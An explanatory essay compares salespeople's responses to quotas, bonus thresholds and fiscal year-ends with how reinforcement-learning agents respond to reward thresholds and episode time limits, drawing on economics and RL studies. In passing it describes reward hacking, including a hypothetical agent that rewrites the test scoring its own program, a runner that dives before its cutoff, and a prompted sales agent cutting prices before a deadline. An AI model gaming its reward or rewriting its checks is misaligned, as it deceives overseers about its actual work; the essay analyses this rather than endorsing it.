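# Reward thresholds, episode endings and the timing of effort: what evidence about people predicts for learning agents

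## Pay plans, rewards and episodes: the ideas needed

Many firms pay salespeople by their results over a fixed period, such as a month or a quarter. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, a way of training software by trial and error, a program earns numerical rewards for what it does during a run of limited length. In both settings, the rule for pay or rewards may change at some level of performance, and the counting stops at some point. Economists and marketing researchers have long studied how people behave near these two boundaries, and some learning programs also change their behavior there.

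Suppose a salesperson earns $10 per sale, plus $500 if she reaches her quota of 100 sales in the quarter. If she is two sales short on the last day, those two sales are worth $520 to her, while any earlier pair was worth $20. She might work late, talk a customer into signing today instead of next week, or write today's date on an order that arrives tomorrow. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated one-legged runner whose reward depended on how far it traveled in a fixed number of steps, and it learned to dive forward just before its time ran out. How similar the two cases are depends on details that everyday words like "target" and "deadline" tend to blur.

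### Rewards, returns and endings

In reinforcement learning the *agent* is the program that chooses actions, and its *environment* is everything it acts on. At each time step the agent receives a description of the environment's current state, picks an action, and gets back a *reward*, which is a single number. The *policy* is the rule that links states to actions, usually as probabilities. An *episode* is one run of the task, after which the software usually resets the environment to a starting state. The *return* is the total reward that the agent collects over an episode, and training adjusts the policy to make it larger. For an episode of T steps, the return from step t onward is

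$$G_{t:T} = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t-1} R_T$$

where R is the reward at each step and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number from 0 to 1 that shrinks later rewards. At γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward 100 steps further off counts for about 37% of its face value. Discounting fades the future gradually. The limit T is harsher, because the sum simply leaves out whatever would have happened after step T.

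Episodes can end in two ways. A *natural ending*, technically called termination, comes from the task, as when a robot falls over or the job is done. A *cutoff*, technically called truncation, comes from an outside limit on steps, time or, for a language model, tokens (the pieces of words it reads and writes). Designers add cutoffs for practical reasons. For example, a cutoff can prevent an agent from wandering in circles forever, according to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, a note on a widely used library of training environments.

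A time limit can be either a termination or a cutoff. If the task is to get as far as possible in 300 steps, the limit is part of the task, and the Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* classes it as termination. If the task is to learn to hop steadily, and the designer stops each run at 300 steps for convenience, the limit is a cutoff. A dive at step 299 is a good solution to the first task but a bad one to the second.

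Many learning methods estimate each state's value, meaning the return the agent can expect from there on. After every step, they move the estimate toward a learning target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimated value of the next state. At a natural ending nothing follows, so the learning target is the reward alone. At a cutoff the task could have gone on, so the method should still add the discounted estimated value of the last state, which is called *bootstrapping at the cutoff*. With a final reward of 1, an estimated value of 50 and γ = 0.99, the learning target is 50.5 with bootstrapping and 1 without it. If the designer treats a cutoff as a natural ending, the agent learns as though everything beyond the cutoff were worthless.

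A *time-aware agent* receives, or can infer, how much of the episode remains. Pardo and colleagues point out that without this information, two states that differ only in the time left look identical to the agent. Its policy then can't change as the end approaches, unless something else it observes, such as the distance already covered, indicates how much time has passed.

### Quotas, notches and kinks

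A *pay period* is the span over which a firm adds up output before working out pay. The simplest pay rule is a *linear plan*, which pays the same amount for every unit at any time. The hundredth sale earns as much as the first, and a sale on March 31 earns as much as one on April 1. A *quota* is an output level that the firm sets in advance and uses to determine pay. Kishore, Rao and colleagues (2013) cite a survey of Fortune 500 companies in which 95% of firms used a sales pay plan with a quota.

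A quota is one example of a *threshold*, a level of performance at which the rule for pay or reward changes. *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016) defines two terms from tax economics for the kinds of change. At a *notch*, the level of pay jumps, as when a salesperson reaches quota and collects a lump-sum bonus. At a *kink*, the level stays continuous but the slope changes, so each further unit earns more or less than the units before it. An accelerating commission, which pays a higher percentage on sales above the threshold, has a kink where the rate goes up. A *cap*, beyond which more output adds nothing to pay, is a kink where the rate drops to zero.

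Real plans mix these elements. *Kinks as Goals* (Kuhn and Yu, 2021) describes the monthly plan at 103 shops of a Chinese menswear company. When a shop reached its sales target, each team member received a lump sum worth $18.76, about 3.5% of average monthly pay, and the commission rate rose to 1.5 times its base level. The target was therefore both a notch and a kink. The rate rose to 1.8 times base at 1.3 times the target, and to twice base at 1.6 times the target. These upper thresholds were pure kinks, with no lump sum.

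A pay period can also contain shorter ones. *Effort or timing* (Steenburgh, 2008) studies an office-equipment maker that paid salespeople a bonus for each of the first three quarters and another for the full year. It also paid a commission on all revenue and an extra commission on revenue above the full-year quota. On September 30, a salesperson could be safely past one threshold and well short of another.

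### Effort, timing and reports

People who complain that quotas invite "gaming" may be describing different behaviors. One is a change in how much a person works, which a threshold can increase or reduce. Steenburgh's example is a salesperson who can sell at most one unit a month and earns a bonus for selling two in a quarter. If she has sold one unit by the end of the second month, she works harder in the third. If she has sold none, she can no longer earn the bonus and gives up. If she has sold two, she has already earned it and relaxes.

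She can also keep her total effort the same and move real output between periods. *Pulling forward* means moving output or results from a later period into the present one, and *pushing back* means the reverse. The goods are still sold, but on a different date and often at a cost. *Paying People to Lie* (Jensen, 2003) describes managers at a heavy-equipment manufacturer who shipped unfinished machines from England to the Netherlands so that they could book the sales in time, then finished assembling them in a warehouse near the customer. Discounts can also shift sales between periods. *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (Larkin, 2014) found that salespeople at a software vendor with an accelerating commission agreed to much lower prices in quarters when they stood to gain from closing a deal, which cost the vendor 6% to 8% of revenue.

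Or she can leave the output as it is and change only the record. Jensen gives the example of the software company Informix, where, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, staff backdated sales agreements to shift revenue into the previous quarter. At another company, managers shipped fruit baskets that weighed the same as the product and booked them as sales. False records can also hide a surplus. When results at the grocery chain Ralphs beat the budget, some executives put the extra money into other accounts instead of reporting it as income. For learning agents, the nearest term is *reward hacking*, which means earning reward in a way the designer did not intend. It is broader than false reporting, but an agent that rewrites the test that scores its own program would be an example of both.

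Extra effort, shifted timing and altered reports leave different patterns in data. Extra effort produces a spike before the period closes and no dip afterward. Pulling orders forward produces a spike and then an equal dip, because those orders are missing from the later month. Pushing orders back produces a dip and then a spike. Altered reports tend to show up in counts of how many people or firms report each level of performance, with too many just past the threshold and too few just short of it.

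None of these traces is conclusive alone. Kuhn and Yu found daily sales piling up at the thresholds in shops where moving sales from one period to another was practically impossible, so a pile-up can come from real work. A backdated contract raises one quarter's sales and lowers the next quarter's, just as a rushed contract does, and only shipping or payment records can tell them apart. Customers' own budgets and year-ends can also affect when they buy. To allow for this, Steenburgh used the revenue of outside resellers, who sold the firm's products but had no reason to bunch their sales at the end of a quarter. Totals for a whole sales force can also hide shifts in timing, because some people may be pulling orders forward while others push theirs back.

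The choice of baseline also affects the estimates. In a preliminary analysis of sales-force averages, Steenburgh first modeled only the year-end. December revenue was roughly 20% above an ordinary month, a rise too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and January revenue was about 29% below, which looks as if orders were only pulled forward. Steenburgh then added the quarterly bonuses to the model, using the same revenue figures. December was now about 77% above the baseline and January about 31% below, so the dip accounted for only 41% of the spike. The first baseline had been too high because it included the busy closing months of the other quarters.

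### Matching pay plans to training

Several features of pay plans have counterparts in the way designers set up training.

| Pay plan | Training | What the two share |
|---|---|---|
| Quota with a bonus | Pass mark: the agent earns reward only if its score reaches a set level | A lump-sum gain at the threshold (a notch) |
| Quarter | Episode | Counting stops at a set point |
| Accelerating commission | Convex reward: reward per unit rises with performance | Further gains are worth more at the top |
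| Cap | Clipped reward: reward stops rising at a maximum | Nothing to gain beyond the limit |

The match between quarter and episode is the weakest. A salesperson who rushes an order through in March still has the same customers in April, with one fewer order to come. Most simulated agents return to a starting state after each episode, and nothing they did in one episode affects what they find in the next. Unless the designer puts several pay periods inside a single episode, such an agent can't pull output forward from a later period or push it into one. It can still use up anything that would have been valuable only after the episode ended, as the diving runner does with its balance.

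### Trained agents and prompted agents

Pay and reward also change behavior in different ways. A salesperson can read a new pay plan and act on it the same day. In reinforcement learning, the training algorithm changes the policy over many episodes by making actions that led to higher returns more likely. The agent doesn't need a description of the threshold or the deadline to learn this way. Pardo and colleagues gave their time-aware agents the remaining time as one extra number, between −1 and 1. That number meant nothing to the agents at the start of training, but it came to affect their behavior because returns depended on it.

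A language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, can respond to a target without any such training. Suppose someone writes in its *prompt*, the text it receives as input, that it must close ten sales by Friday, and connects it to software that lets it send messages and take orders. Developers call this system an agent too. But the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed while it works, and the "ten sales" are only words in its input. If it starts to cut prices on Thursday, that tendency was already in the model. The tendency may come from earlier training with rewards, or from what people have written about quotas and deadlines in the text it learned from. In the latter case, the model resembles a salesperson because it learned from accounts of salespeople, so its behavior is poor independent evidence of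 how incentives work.

So evidence about one kind of agent is not evidence about the other. The runner's dive shows what a reward with a time limit can produce over many episodes, but it gives no reason to expect a language model to rush when it reads that time is short. Nor does a prompted model cutting corners before a deadline show whether a pass mark in training would create that habit. To find out, a researcher has to change the reward, train the model again and compare the results. Both routes can also affect the same system, when developers train a language model on pass-or-fail rewards and a user later gives it a target in a prompt. Separating their effects then takes an experiment that varies the training and the prompt one at a time.

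## What theory predicts near a threshold

### Moving output between two periods

Suppose a salesperson works for two periods, with a quota of 100 units in each and a bonus of 10 each time she meets it. Her customers would normally buy 94 units in the first period and 108 in the second, which would earn her one bonus. If she persuades them to buy 6 of the later units early, she sells 100 and then 102 and earns two bonuses, but the firm still sells 202 units in total.

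Pushing orders back can also earn her a bonus. With natural sales of 70 and 90, she earns no bonus. If she holds 10 orders over from the first period, she sells 60 and then 100, and earns one bonus. Pulling orders forward would earn her the same bonus, but she would have to move 30 of them.

If moving orders cost nothing, the separate quotas would hardly matter, because she could earn one bonus whenever the two periods' sales totaled at least 100, and two whenever they totaled at least 200. But a move usually costs something, such as a discount or a favor from a customer. At a cost of 1 per unit, moving 6 units to gain a bonus of 10 is worthwhile, but moving 30 is not. So theory predicts the most shifting when sales are already close to the quota. She also has to guess the next period's sales. If natural sales in the second period turn out to be 103 instead of 108, pulling 6 forward leaves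 her with 100 and 97, so she has paid to get one bonus early and lost the other.

Now suppose the firm uses a linear plan that pays 1 per unit. She earns 202 whether she sells 94 and then 108 or 100 and then 102, and she earns 160 whether she sells 70 and then 90 or 60 and then 100. Neither move gains her anything, provided she doesn't mind when the money arrives. If she values next period's pay at a discount factor g below 1, a unit sold now is worth 1 to her and a unit sold next period is worth g, so pulling one unit forward gains her 1 − g. At g = 0.99, pulling 6 units forward gains her 0.06.

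That gain is the same for every unit, however much she has already sold, so it gives her no special reason to act near a quota. The gain can still be large for a learning agent that brings a reward forward by many steps, because the discount usually applies at every step.

### When the best action depends on the score

In an ordinary reinforcement-learning task, the agent can ignore the reward it has already collected, because that reward adds the same amount to the return whatever the agent does next. Past reward does matter when there is a threshold on the total. If a bonus requires 100 sales, a salesperson with 98 on the last day should try for two more, while a colleague with 40 has no reason to bother, even if they have the same customers. A policy that observes only the customers would choose the same action in both cases, so the designer has to add the time left and the accumulated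 reward to the state.

McMillen and Veloso (2007), in *Thresholded Rewards*, studied such problems because of RoboCup, an international robot soccer competition in which winning a match matters much more than the final score. For the 2005 competition, their team had written a rule by hand that the goalkeeper would join the attack if the robots were losing with less than two minutes left. In the third-place match, the goalkeeper nearly scored in the final seconds. The researchers then looked for a way to compute the best rule instead of guessing it.

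In *Optimal and Approximate Policies for Winning Timed, Zero-Sum Games*, McMillen (2007) analyzes a simplified match of 100 steps. At each step, the team chooses one of three plays.

| Play | Chance of scoring | Chance of conceding | Average change in goal difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Offensive | 25% | 50% | −0.25 |
| Defensive | 1% | 2% | −0.01 |

The team receives a reward only at the end of the match: +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. A team that maximizes its expected goal difference, ignoring the score and the clock, always chooses the balanced play. It wins 43.63% of matches, loses 43.63% and ties 12.74%. The best policy wins about 50%, loses 35% and ties 15% by sometimes choosing plays that lower the expected goal difference.

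The next table shows why, using the case where one step remains. For each play, it gives the probability of winning minus the probability of losing, calculated from the chances above.

| Score with one step left | Balanced | Offensive | Defensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| One goal behind | −0.95 | −0.75 | −0.99 |
| Level | 0 | −0.25 | −0.01 |
| One goal ahead | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

A team one goal behind will lose unless it scores. The offensive play gives it a 25% chance of a tie, compared with 5% for the balanced play. The 50% chance of conceding does not matter, because losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one. A team one goal ahead gains nothing from another goal, so it picks the play least likely to let the opponents score.

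McMillen's algorithm finds the whole policy by working backward from the last step. With two steps left and the score level, the balanced play is worth about 0.01 instead of 0, because the team can defend its lead if it scores, which is worth 0.98, and attack if it concedes, which limits the loss in value to −0.75. Over 100 steps, these small advantages add up to a gap of about 15 percentage points between the chances of winning and losing. Early in the match, the team plays balanced unless the goal difference is large. As time runs out, it attacks or defends at smaller differences.

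Once the goal difference is larger than the number of steps left, no play can change the result. The simulated team then chooses balanced play by default, since no play takes more effort than another. A person who finds work tiring would stop, like Steenburgh's salesperson who has missed the bonus or already secured it.

Adding the time and the score to the state makes the problem much bigger. This match has only three basic states (a goal for, a goal against, or neither), but combining them with the time and the score gives about 61,000 states, about 30,000 of which can occur in play. The number grows with the square of the match length. The solution also assumes that the opponents ignore the score and the clock. A real team with a one-goal lead would probably defend too, making attacks against it less likely to succeed.

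McMillen's team knew all the probabilities in advance. An agent that has to learn them during the run must also decide how long to explore, and a threshold affects this choice too. McMillen (2006), in *Thresholded-Rewards Reinforcement Learning*, put agents on a line of 20 squares for 1,000 steps. Some nearby squares gave a reward of ½ per step, and the farthest square gave 1. An agent that settled nearby could collect almost 500 in total, so it had to find the farthest square to reach the threshold of 500. One type of agent explored at random until simulations based on what it had learned gave a high enough probability of reaching the threshold. It reached 500 in 38% of trials. The best version of a standard method, which explores less and less over time regardless of the threshold, reached it in 11%.

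An easy threshold has the reverse effect. McMillen notes that an agent with a target of 200 could settle for moving back and forth between a square with a reward of ½ and one with no reward. This meets the target, so the agent stops looking for anything better.

### Why linear pay can be optimal

Economists have also asked when a firm should set a threshold, and in the simplest models a threshold looks almost perfect. The Nobel lecture *Pay for Performance and Beyond* (Holmstrom, 2018) describes an example by James Mirrlees. A worker chooses a level of effort once, and output equals this effort plus normally distributed noise. The firm pays a fixed wage unless output falls below a very low threshold, in which case it imposes a harsh penalty. By lowering the threshold and raising the penalty, the firm can come as close as it likes to the result it would get by watching the worker directly.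 Terrible output is far more likely after low effort than after high effort, so the firm almost never punishes a worker who made a high effort.

Holmstrom calls the example extremely unrealistic. The scheme depends on the worker choosing effort without seeing any results. A salesperson who can follow her progress through the month will respond to it. She may save orders for the next month if she is far below her target near the end of this one, or if she has already reached it.

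In one version of the model in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1987), an agent sells either one unit or nothing in each of many periods. It sees all its earlier results before it chooses how hard to work in the next period, and the firm pays it at the end. The firm can base pay on the entire sequence of sales, so it could set a quota, reward winning streaks or pay extra for a late recovery. The best plan is a base wage plus the same bonus for every sale, whenever it happens. Total pay is therefore linear in total sales, and the agent works equally hard in every period.

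The result needs two assumptions about the agent's preferences. One is *constant absolute risk aversion*, also called exponential utility, which means the agent dislikes a gamble over $100 just as much when it has earned a lot as when it has earned little. The other is that effort has a cost in money. With both assumptions, a good or bad start doesn't affect what the agent wants to do next, so the firm has no reason to change the payment for the next sale. If success made the agent less interested in money but no less averse to work, the firm would have to pay more for later sales to keep it working.

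The agent also needs a rich choice of actions. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that it can exploit complicated, nonlinear pay rules because it can adjust its effort repeatedly as it sees its results. Mirrlees's worker can't do this, because he makes only one choice.

The exact result is fragile because pay linear in profits also requires continuous time and normally distributed noise, as Edmans and Gabaix (2009) point out in *Tractability in Incentive Contracting*. They cite work by Mueller showing that linear pay is no longer optimal if the agent can change its effort only at set moments, even when there are many of them. But Edmans and Gabaix also derive linear pay in a different model, where the agent sees each period's random disturbance before it chooses its effort. The pay plan then has to provide enough incentive in every situation the agent might face, not just on average. If effort has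 a cost in money, the cheapest such plan is linear, whatever the agent's attitude to risk.

How steep should a linear plan be? In the continuous-time version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the best share of each extra unit for the agent to keep is

$$\alpha^* = \frac{1}{1 + r\sigma^2 c''}$$

where r is the agent's risk aversion, σ² is the variance of the noise, and c″ measures how quickly extra effort becomes more costly. If rσ²c″ equals 1, the agent keeps half. A larger share would make it work harder, but would also expose it to more luck, and the firm would have to pay it for bearing that risk.

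Standard reinforcement learning maximizes the expected return, so it treats the agent as risk-neutral, with r = 0. The formula then gives a share of 1, as if the agent had rented the business for a fixed fee. There is no longer a trade-off between incentives and insurance, so the assumption of constant absolute risk aversion isn't needed. Linear pay still resists gaming, because the next unit earns the same amount whatever the agent has produced so far, regardless of its risk preferences. Whether a linear plan is also best for a firm with a risk-neutral agent depends on other things, including how much the agent can lose and whether it can gamble.

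### Adding risk to reach a threshold

An agent that is short of a threshold can try to reach it by taking a risk. Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2020), in *Optimal contracts with a risk-taking agent*, analyze an agent who can do this without extra effort. The agent first chooses how hard to work and privately sees a preliminary output x. It can then add any random noise that keeps the average output at x. The firm sees only the final output and bases pay on it. A fund manager who is behind late in the year can do something similar by buying riskier investments.

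With the bonus of 10 for reaching 100, an agent with a preliminary output of 94 earns nothing if it plays safe. If output can't fall below zero, its best gamble produces 100 with a probability of 94% and zero otherwise. This keeps its average output at 94 but raises its expected bonus to 9.4. At 70, the best gamble reaches 100 with a probability of 70%, for an expected bonus of 7. Above 100, gambling can't help. So the agent's expected pay rises by 0.1 for each unit up to 100 and then stays at 10, as it would under a commission of 0.1 per unit capped at 100 units. When these gambles are available, the jump in pay at the quota doesn't affect how hard a risk-neutral agent wants to work.

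The general rule is that only the *concave envelope* of the pay schedule matters. This is the lowest curve that lies on or above the schedule everywhere and never becomes steeper as output rises. On a graph, it has the shape of a string stretched tightly over the top of the schedule. If v(y) is what the agent gets from final output y, its height at preliminary output x is

$$v^c(x) = \sup\{(1-p)\,v(w) + p\,v(z) : (1-p)w + pz = x\}$$

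where w and z are the two possible results of a gamble and p is the probability of z. The symbol "sup" means the best value that any such gamble can reach or approach.

A firm therefore gains nothing from a plan that pays increasingly more per unit, since the agent can reach the envelope by gambling. If either side dislikes risk, the firm does strictly better by offering the envelope directly. Barron and colleagues then show that a linear plan is optimal for a risk-neutral agent with *limited liability*, meaning that the firm can't make it pay more than a certain amount when things go badly. If the agent couldn't gamble, the firm would prefer to save its money for the very best results, because large rewards for rare successes motivate the agent cheaply. Gambling rules this out. A plan that flattens as output rises wouldn't invite gambling, but it would motivate the agent less than a linear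 plan, which is as steep at the top as a plan can be without inviting gambles.

These results change if the agent loses something by gambling, and loses more with wider gambles. The firm can then pay somewhat more per unit at high outputs, and the best plan becomes linear only as the loss from gambling becomes small. The soccer team's offensive play involves such a loss, since it gives up a quarter of a goal per step on average. Diamond (1995), in *Managerial Incentives*, considered an agent who can use fair gambles to add risk and fair insurance to reduce it. For that agent, proportional pay costs the firm no more than any other plan that induces effort.

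Barron and colleagues prove that the same mathematics applies to timing. Suppose a shop has a steady demand of 94 units a month for 100 months and faces the same quota and bonus every month. It never earns the bonus if it sells evenly, but if it can move sales freely between months, it can sell 100 units in 94 of them and nothing in the other 6, earning 94 bonuses. Its average bonus is then 9.4 a month, the same as the expected bonus from the gamble. Here the share of months at each output level replaces the probability. An accelerating commission likewise encourages a shop to bunch its sales, and a cap encourages it to spread them out.

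For the match to be exact, the agent must know its total output, be able to move it at no cost, and not care when it gets paid. The firm must also use the same pay schedule throughout. Barron and colleagues accept that this condition is restrictive, since a firm that could vary the schedule could prevent gaming by paying only for output at one particular moment. But they consider it realistic in many settings because firms tend to keep a plan fixed for a quarter or a year.

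The envelope describes how any agent that maximizes expected pay will respond, so it also applies to a trained agent if its environment offers such gambles. The proof that linear pay is best for the firm transfers less well, because it depends on the firm wanting to spend little on pay. Rewards in training cost nothing, and a designer can multiply them all by ten without changing the best policy.

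### The case for quotas

Saving on pay is also the main argument for quotas. Oyer (2000), in *A Theory of Sales Quotas with Limited Liability and Rent Sharing*, showed that a lump-sum bonus for reaching a quota can be the best possible plan. In the basic model, the salesperson is risk-neutral, has limited liability, and earns more than the minimum needed to keep her in the job, perhaps because she has skills specific to it. The firm therefore wants the most effort for each dollar it expects to pay.

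Suppose extra effort would raise a salesperson's chance of selling at least 100 units from 45% to 50%, and her chance of selling at least 130 from 16% to 20%. To make this effort worth $100 to her, her firm could offer a $2,000 bonus at 100 units (5% of $2,000 is $100) or a $2,500 bonus at 130 units (4% of $2,500 is $100). The second bonus is larger, but the firm would pay it only 20% of the time, so its expected cost is $500, compared with $1,000 for the first. Rewarding sales at both levels would waste money, so the firm puts the entire bonus at the level where each expected dollar motivates her most.

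In *Impact of Inventory on Quota-Bonus Contracts with Rent Sharing*, Dai and Jerath (2016) restate Oyer's model and identify this level as the one with the highest *hazard rate*, which is roughly the chance that sales stop at a given level once they have reached it. If the hazard rate rises and then falls, the best quota is somewhere in the middle. For many common distributions, including the normal and the uniform, the hazard rate keeps rising. The firm would then keep raising the quota until nobody could reach it, so no workable plan exists. Dai and Jerath show that limited stock can solve this problem. A firm can't observe demand beyond what it has in stock, so the best plan pays a bonus for selling out.

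Oyer reaches the opposite conclusion from Barron and colleagues about a risk-neutral agent because their models allow the agent to do different things. Oyer's salesperson chooses her effort once. She can't see her progress, add risk or move orders between periods. If she could gamble freely at fair odds, the firm would lose the advantage of paying only for rare successes.

A quota can be a good choice even when agents game it. *Multiperiod Contracting and Salesperson Effort Profiles* examines a risk-neutral agent with limited liability who works for two periods. Under some conditions, the most profitable plan leads the agent to put off work until the second period, to give up after a bad start or to relax after a good one. The firm loses some sales, but saves more on pay than those sales would have earned. This can hold even when the agent can shift demand between periods. A late burst of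 sales therefore doesn't prove that a pay plan is badly designed. To judge the plan, a researcher needs to compare profits under different plans, for example before and after a firm replaces bonuses with commissions.

A designer of training rewards has no wage bill to reduce, so this defense of quotas doesn't apply. A threshold may still be justified if the task itself has one, as when a soccer team needs to win or a traveler needs to catch a train. In such tasks, it is right to take more risk when behind. But if the designer wants as much output as possible and uses a pass mark as a convenient substitute, the same behavior is a fault.

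### What a learned policy has to observe

*R2L* (Farhi, 2025) uses an example similar to catching a train to illustrate agents that maximize the probability of reaching a given return. The agent has to choose the route most likely to get it there within a time limit. Suppose one road always takes 35 minutes, while another takes either 20 or 60 minutes with equal probability. With 40 minutes left, the agent should take the first road. With 30 minutes left, it should take the second, even though that road is slower on average, because the first would certainly make it late.

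Farhi's method adds the return that the agent still needs to the state. If the agent needs a return of ρ and its next reward is r, then from the following step onward it needs

$$\rho' = \frac{\rho - r}{\gamma}$$

Without discounting, the reward still needed is the threshold minus the rewards collected so far. Farhi proves that once the state includes this number, maximizing the chance of success becomes an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. Existing algorithms can then solve it with small changes. When the run has a fixed length, the agent also needs to know how much time remains, which is information Pardo and colleagues gave their time-aware agents.

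The agent needs this information after training too. Vamplew and Foale make this point in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026), for agents that receive several kinds of reward and are scored by a nonlinear function of the totals. In their example, the agent first receives 4 points of one of two kinds, with equal probability. It then chooses which kind to add 4 more points to, and its final score is the smaller of the two totals. If it knows what it received first, it adds to the other kind and always scores 4. If it doesn't know, it chooses wrongly half the time and scores 2 on average.

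Normally, a trained agent with a fixed policy no longer needs rewards, so developers can remove the equipment that measured them. A robot that learned to fold clothes using motion sensors and thermal cameras might work without them. But if its policy depends on accumulated reward, it needs either those sensors or a model that estimates the rewards, and the estimates may not be good enough. In Vamplew and Foale's example, a model that predicts the average first reward would output 2 points of each kind every time, which is useless for making the second choice. They then add an option that gives 3 points of each kind for certain. An agent that can see its rewards in use should turn this down and score 4, while an agent that can't should accept it, because 3 is better than an average of 2. The best policy near a threshold therefore depends on what the agent will be able to observe in use.

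A threshold can still influence an agent that never sees its score, but the agent can't adjust its behavior to that score. If every training match began with the soccer team one goal behind and one step left, the team would learn to attack without knowing the score, but it couldn't learn to attack when behind and defend when ahead. Similarly, a sales agent that can't observe its running total might learn to work harder or take more risks in general, but it couldn't learn to speed up at 98 sales and relax at 100.

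Hiding the score doesn't always prevent this, because the agent may be able to work it out. In some environments a given state always comes with the same accumulated reward, so the state alone reveals it. A sales agent that sees how much stock is left can tell how much it has sold, and a language model can add up its sales if its input includes a record of them. A researcher testing whether an agent responds to its distance from a quota would have to remove these clues as well as the score.

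## Records of people at quotas, bonus limits and period ends

A salesperson usually knows how far she is from her quota, so theory predicts that her behavior will change with that distance. This is hard to check from company records, which show what she sold and when, but not what she would have sold under a different plan. Researchers have to estimate that, and most disagreements in this field are about how they do it.

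### Sales around the fiscal year-end

A fiscal year is the 12-month period over which a company adds up its results, and it can end in any month. That variation helps researchers separate the effects of pay from the effects of the calendar. If customers buy more machines every June because of a trade fair, sales should rise in June at every firm in the industry. If salespeople are instead trying to meet annual quotas, June sales should rise most at firms whose fiscal years end in June.

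Oyer (1998), in *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts*, used this difference to study US manufacturers. After adjusting for the time of the calendar year, he found that sales were higher at the end of the fiscal year than in the middle, and lower at the beginning. By his estimates, as quoted by Steenburgh, sales of office machines rose by 4.3% at the end of the fiscal year and fell by 4.4% at the start of the next. The figures were 5.3% and 6.4% for computers, and 6.2% and 4.1% for optical supplies.

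Rises and falls of similar size suggest that salespeople pulled orders forward, but the same pattern would also appear if they worked harder at the end of the year and then worked less for a few weeks. Oyer also didn't see the pay contracts and had to assume that incentives ran to the end of the fiscal year. Steenburgh showed that leaving quarterly bonuses out of the analysis can make extra effort look like shifted orders.

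In an earlier working paper, *The Effect of Sales Incentives on Business Seasonality*, Oyer (1995) found that average prices in many industries were substantially lower toward the end of the fiscal year, though not by enough to explain the whole sales pattern. The size of the pattern also varied with the type of product, how firms distributed it and how often salespeople changed jobs. Oyer interpreted this to mean that all salespeople can vary their effort, but only some can influence when their customers buy.

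One weakness of this method is that firms choose when their fiscal years end. Binz and Kapons (2025), in *The Fourth-Quarter Earnings Effect*, studied company accounts from 1989 to 2023 and again found higher sales in the last fiscal quarter. They point out that retailers tend to end their fiscal years in December or January, just after the Christmas rush. Comparing firms in the same industry and month removes busy seasons that the whole industry shares but not those specific to one firm, so part of the fiscal-year pattern could reflect why firms chose their year-end dates.

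### Discounts in software sales

Larkin avoided some of these problems by studying individual deals at the software vendor with the accelerating commission. Enterprise software is well suited to moving deals between quarters. *The Cost of Comp Plans* (Kwak, 2014), a blog post by someone who had worked at two enterprise software companies, describes large, expensive systems that can take years to sell. After negotiating that long, a salesperson may be able to bring the signing forward by a few weeks.

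A salesperson can sometimes earn more by offering a discount to close a deal before the quarter ends, as an invented example shows. Suppose the commission is 5% on the first $1 million of sales in a quarter and 10% on anything above that. A salesperson who has already sold $1 million this quarter is negotiating a $500,000 deal. She earns $50,000 if it closes now, but only $25,000 if it closes next quarter and her total for that quarter stays below $1 million. She could offer the customer 20% off to sign now and still earn $40,000. That is $15,000 more than she would earn by waiting, but the vendor loses $100,000 in revenue.

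The discount is useful evidence because extra effort doesn't explain it. A salesperson who works harder might close more deals, but she would have no reason to accept lower prices in the quarters when her commission is highest. Another possible explanation is that the vendor deliberately charged less to some customers who happened to buy in those quarters, but Larkin's checks did not support this.

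Larkin estimated that mispricing cost 6% to 8% of revenue. That figure leaves out any gains from the commission plan, which may have made salespeople work harder or attracted better ones. It also comes from a single vendor whose salespeople could influence both the price and the date of a deal.

### Effort among office-equipment sellers

Steenburgh had 50,106 monthly revenue records for 2,570 office equipment salespeople, covering January 1999 to December 2001. Equipment prices ranged from under $1,000 to several hundred thousand dollars. Unlike Oyer, he knew the pay plan and each person's quota, and he could compare each person's sales with their own normal level.

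He sorted the salespeople by how much of their quota they had reached just before the last month of each bonus period. Then he estimated how much their revenue differed from its baseline in that month and the next. He counted any later drop as shifted orders and the rest of the rise as extra effort. The next table gives his estimates for the full-year quota, in thousands of dollars per salesperson. The average baseline was about 71.

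| Share of full-year quota reached by the end of November | Change in December | Change in January |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | +92.4 | −9.6 |
| 11/12 to all | +59.4 | −11.3 |
| 8/12 to 11/12 | +80.5 | −10.8 |
| 4/12 to 8/12 | +49.0 | −0.8 |
| Up to 4/12 | +22.6 | −2.6 |
| None | −25.8 | −6.0 |

Averaged over everyone, revenue rose by $62,000 in December and fell by $6,300 in January, so pulling sales forward from January would account for about 10% of the rise. None of the January changes in the table differs significantly from zero. Steenburgh concludes that the bonuses mainly made people work harder.

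His estimates don't rule out some shifting. The 90% interval for the average January change runs from −$12,300 to +$300, barely including zero. The dip is clearer in the largest group, the 1,512 account managers who sold the most basic products. Among those who had already reached their full-year quota by the end of November, revenue rose by $75,200 in December and then fell by $16,000 in January, a drop more than three times the estimate's standard deviation. They had a reason to move January orders into December, because a December sale, unlike a January one, earned the extra commission for revenue above the quota.

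Steenburgh had expected to find more shifting of orders, since these salespeople had close contact with their customers, and many customers were replacing old machines and could wait. Management oversight may explain some of the difference. Managers met each salesperson at least monthly to discuss every prospective customer, which would have made it hard to hold orders back, but they had no reason to stop anyone from pulling orders forward.

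Steenburgh favors the explanation that customers decided when sales happened. Even the outside resellers, who had no year-end bonus to earn, sold far more in December and far less in January. If customers buy when their budgets allow, a salesperson has to close the deal then or lose it. This agrees with Oyer's suggestion that only some salespeople can change when their customers buy, and it may explain why Larkin's software sellers behaved differently.

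Steenburgh's calculation also depends heavily on the reseller figures, which his model uses to predict how much each salesperson would have sold without the bonus. By that estimate, customers' buying cycles lowered January revenue by about $27,000 per salesperson, leaving the $6,300 as possible shifting. But the resellers served small and rural customers, who may have had different budgets from the large corporations and government agencies that the firm's own staff served. If buying cycles lowered January sales more for the resellers than for the firm's own staff, the model understates how many orders salespeople pulled forward.

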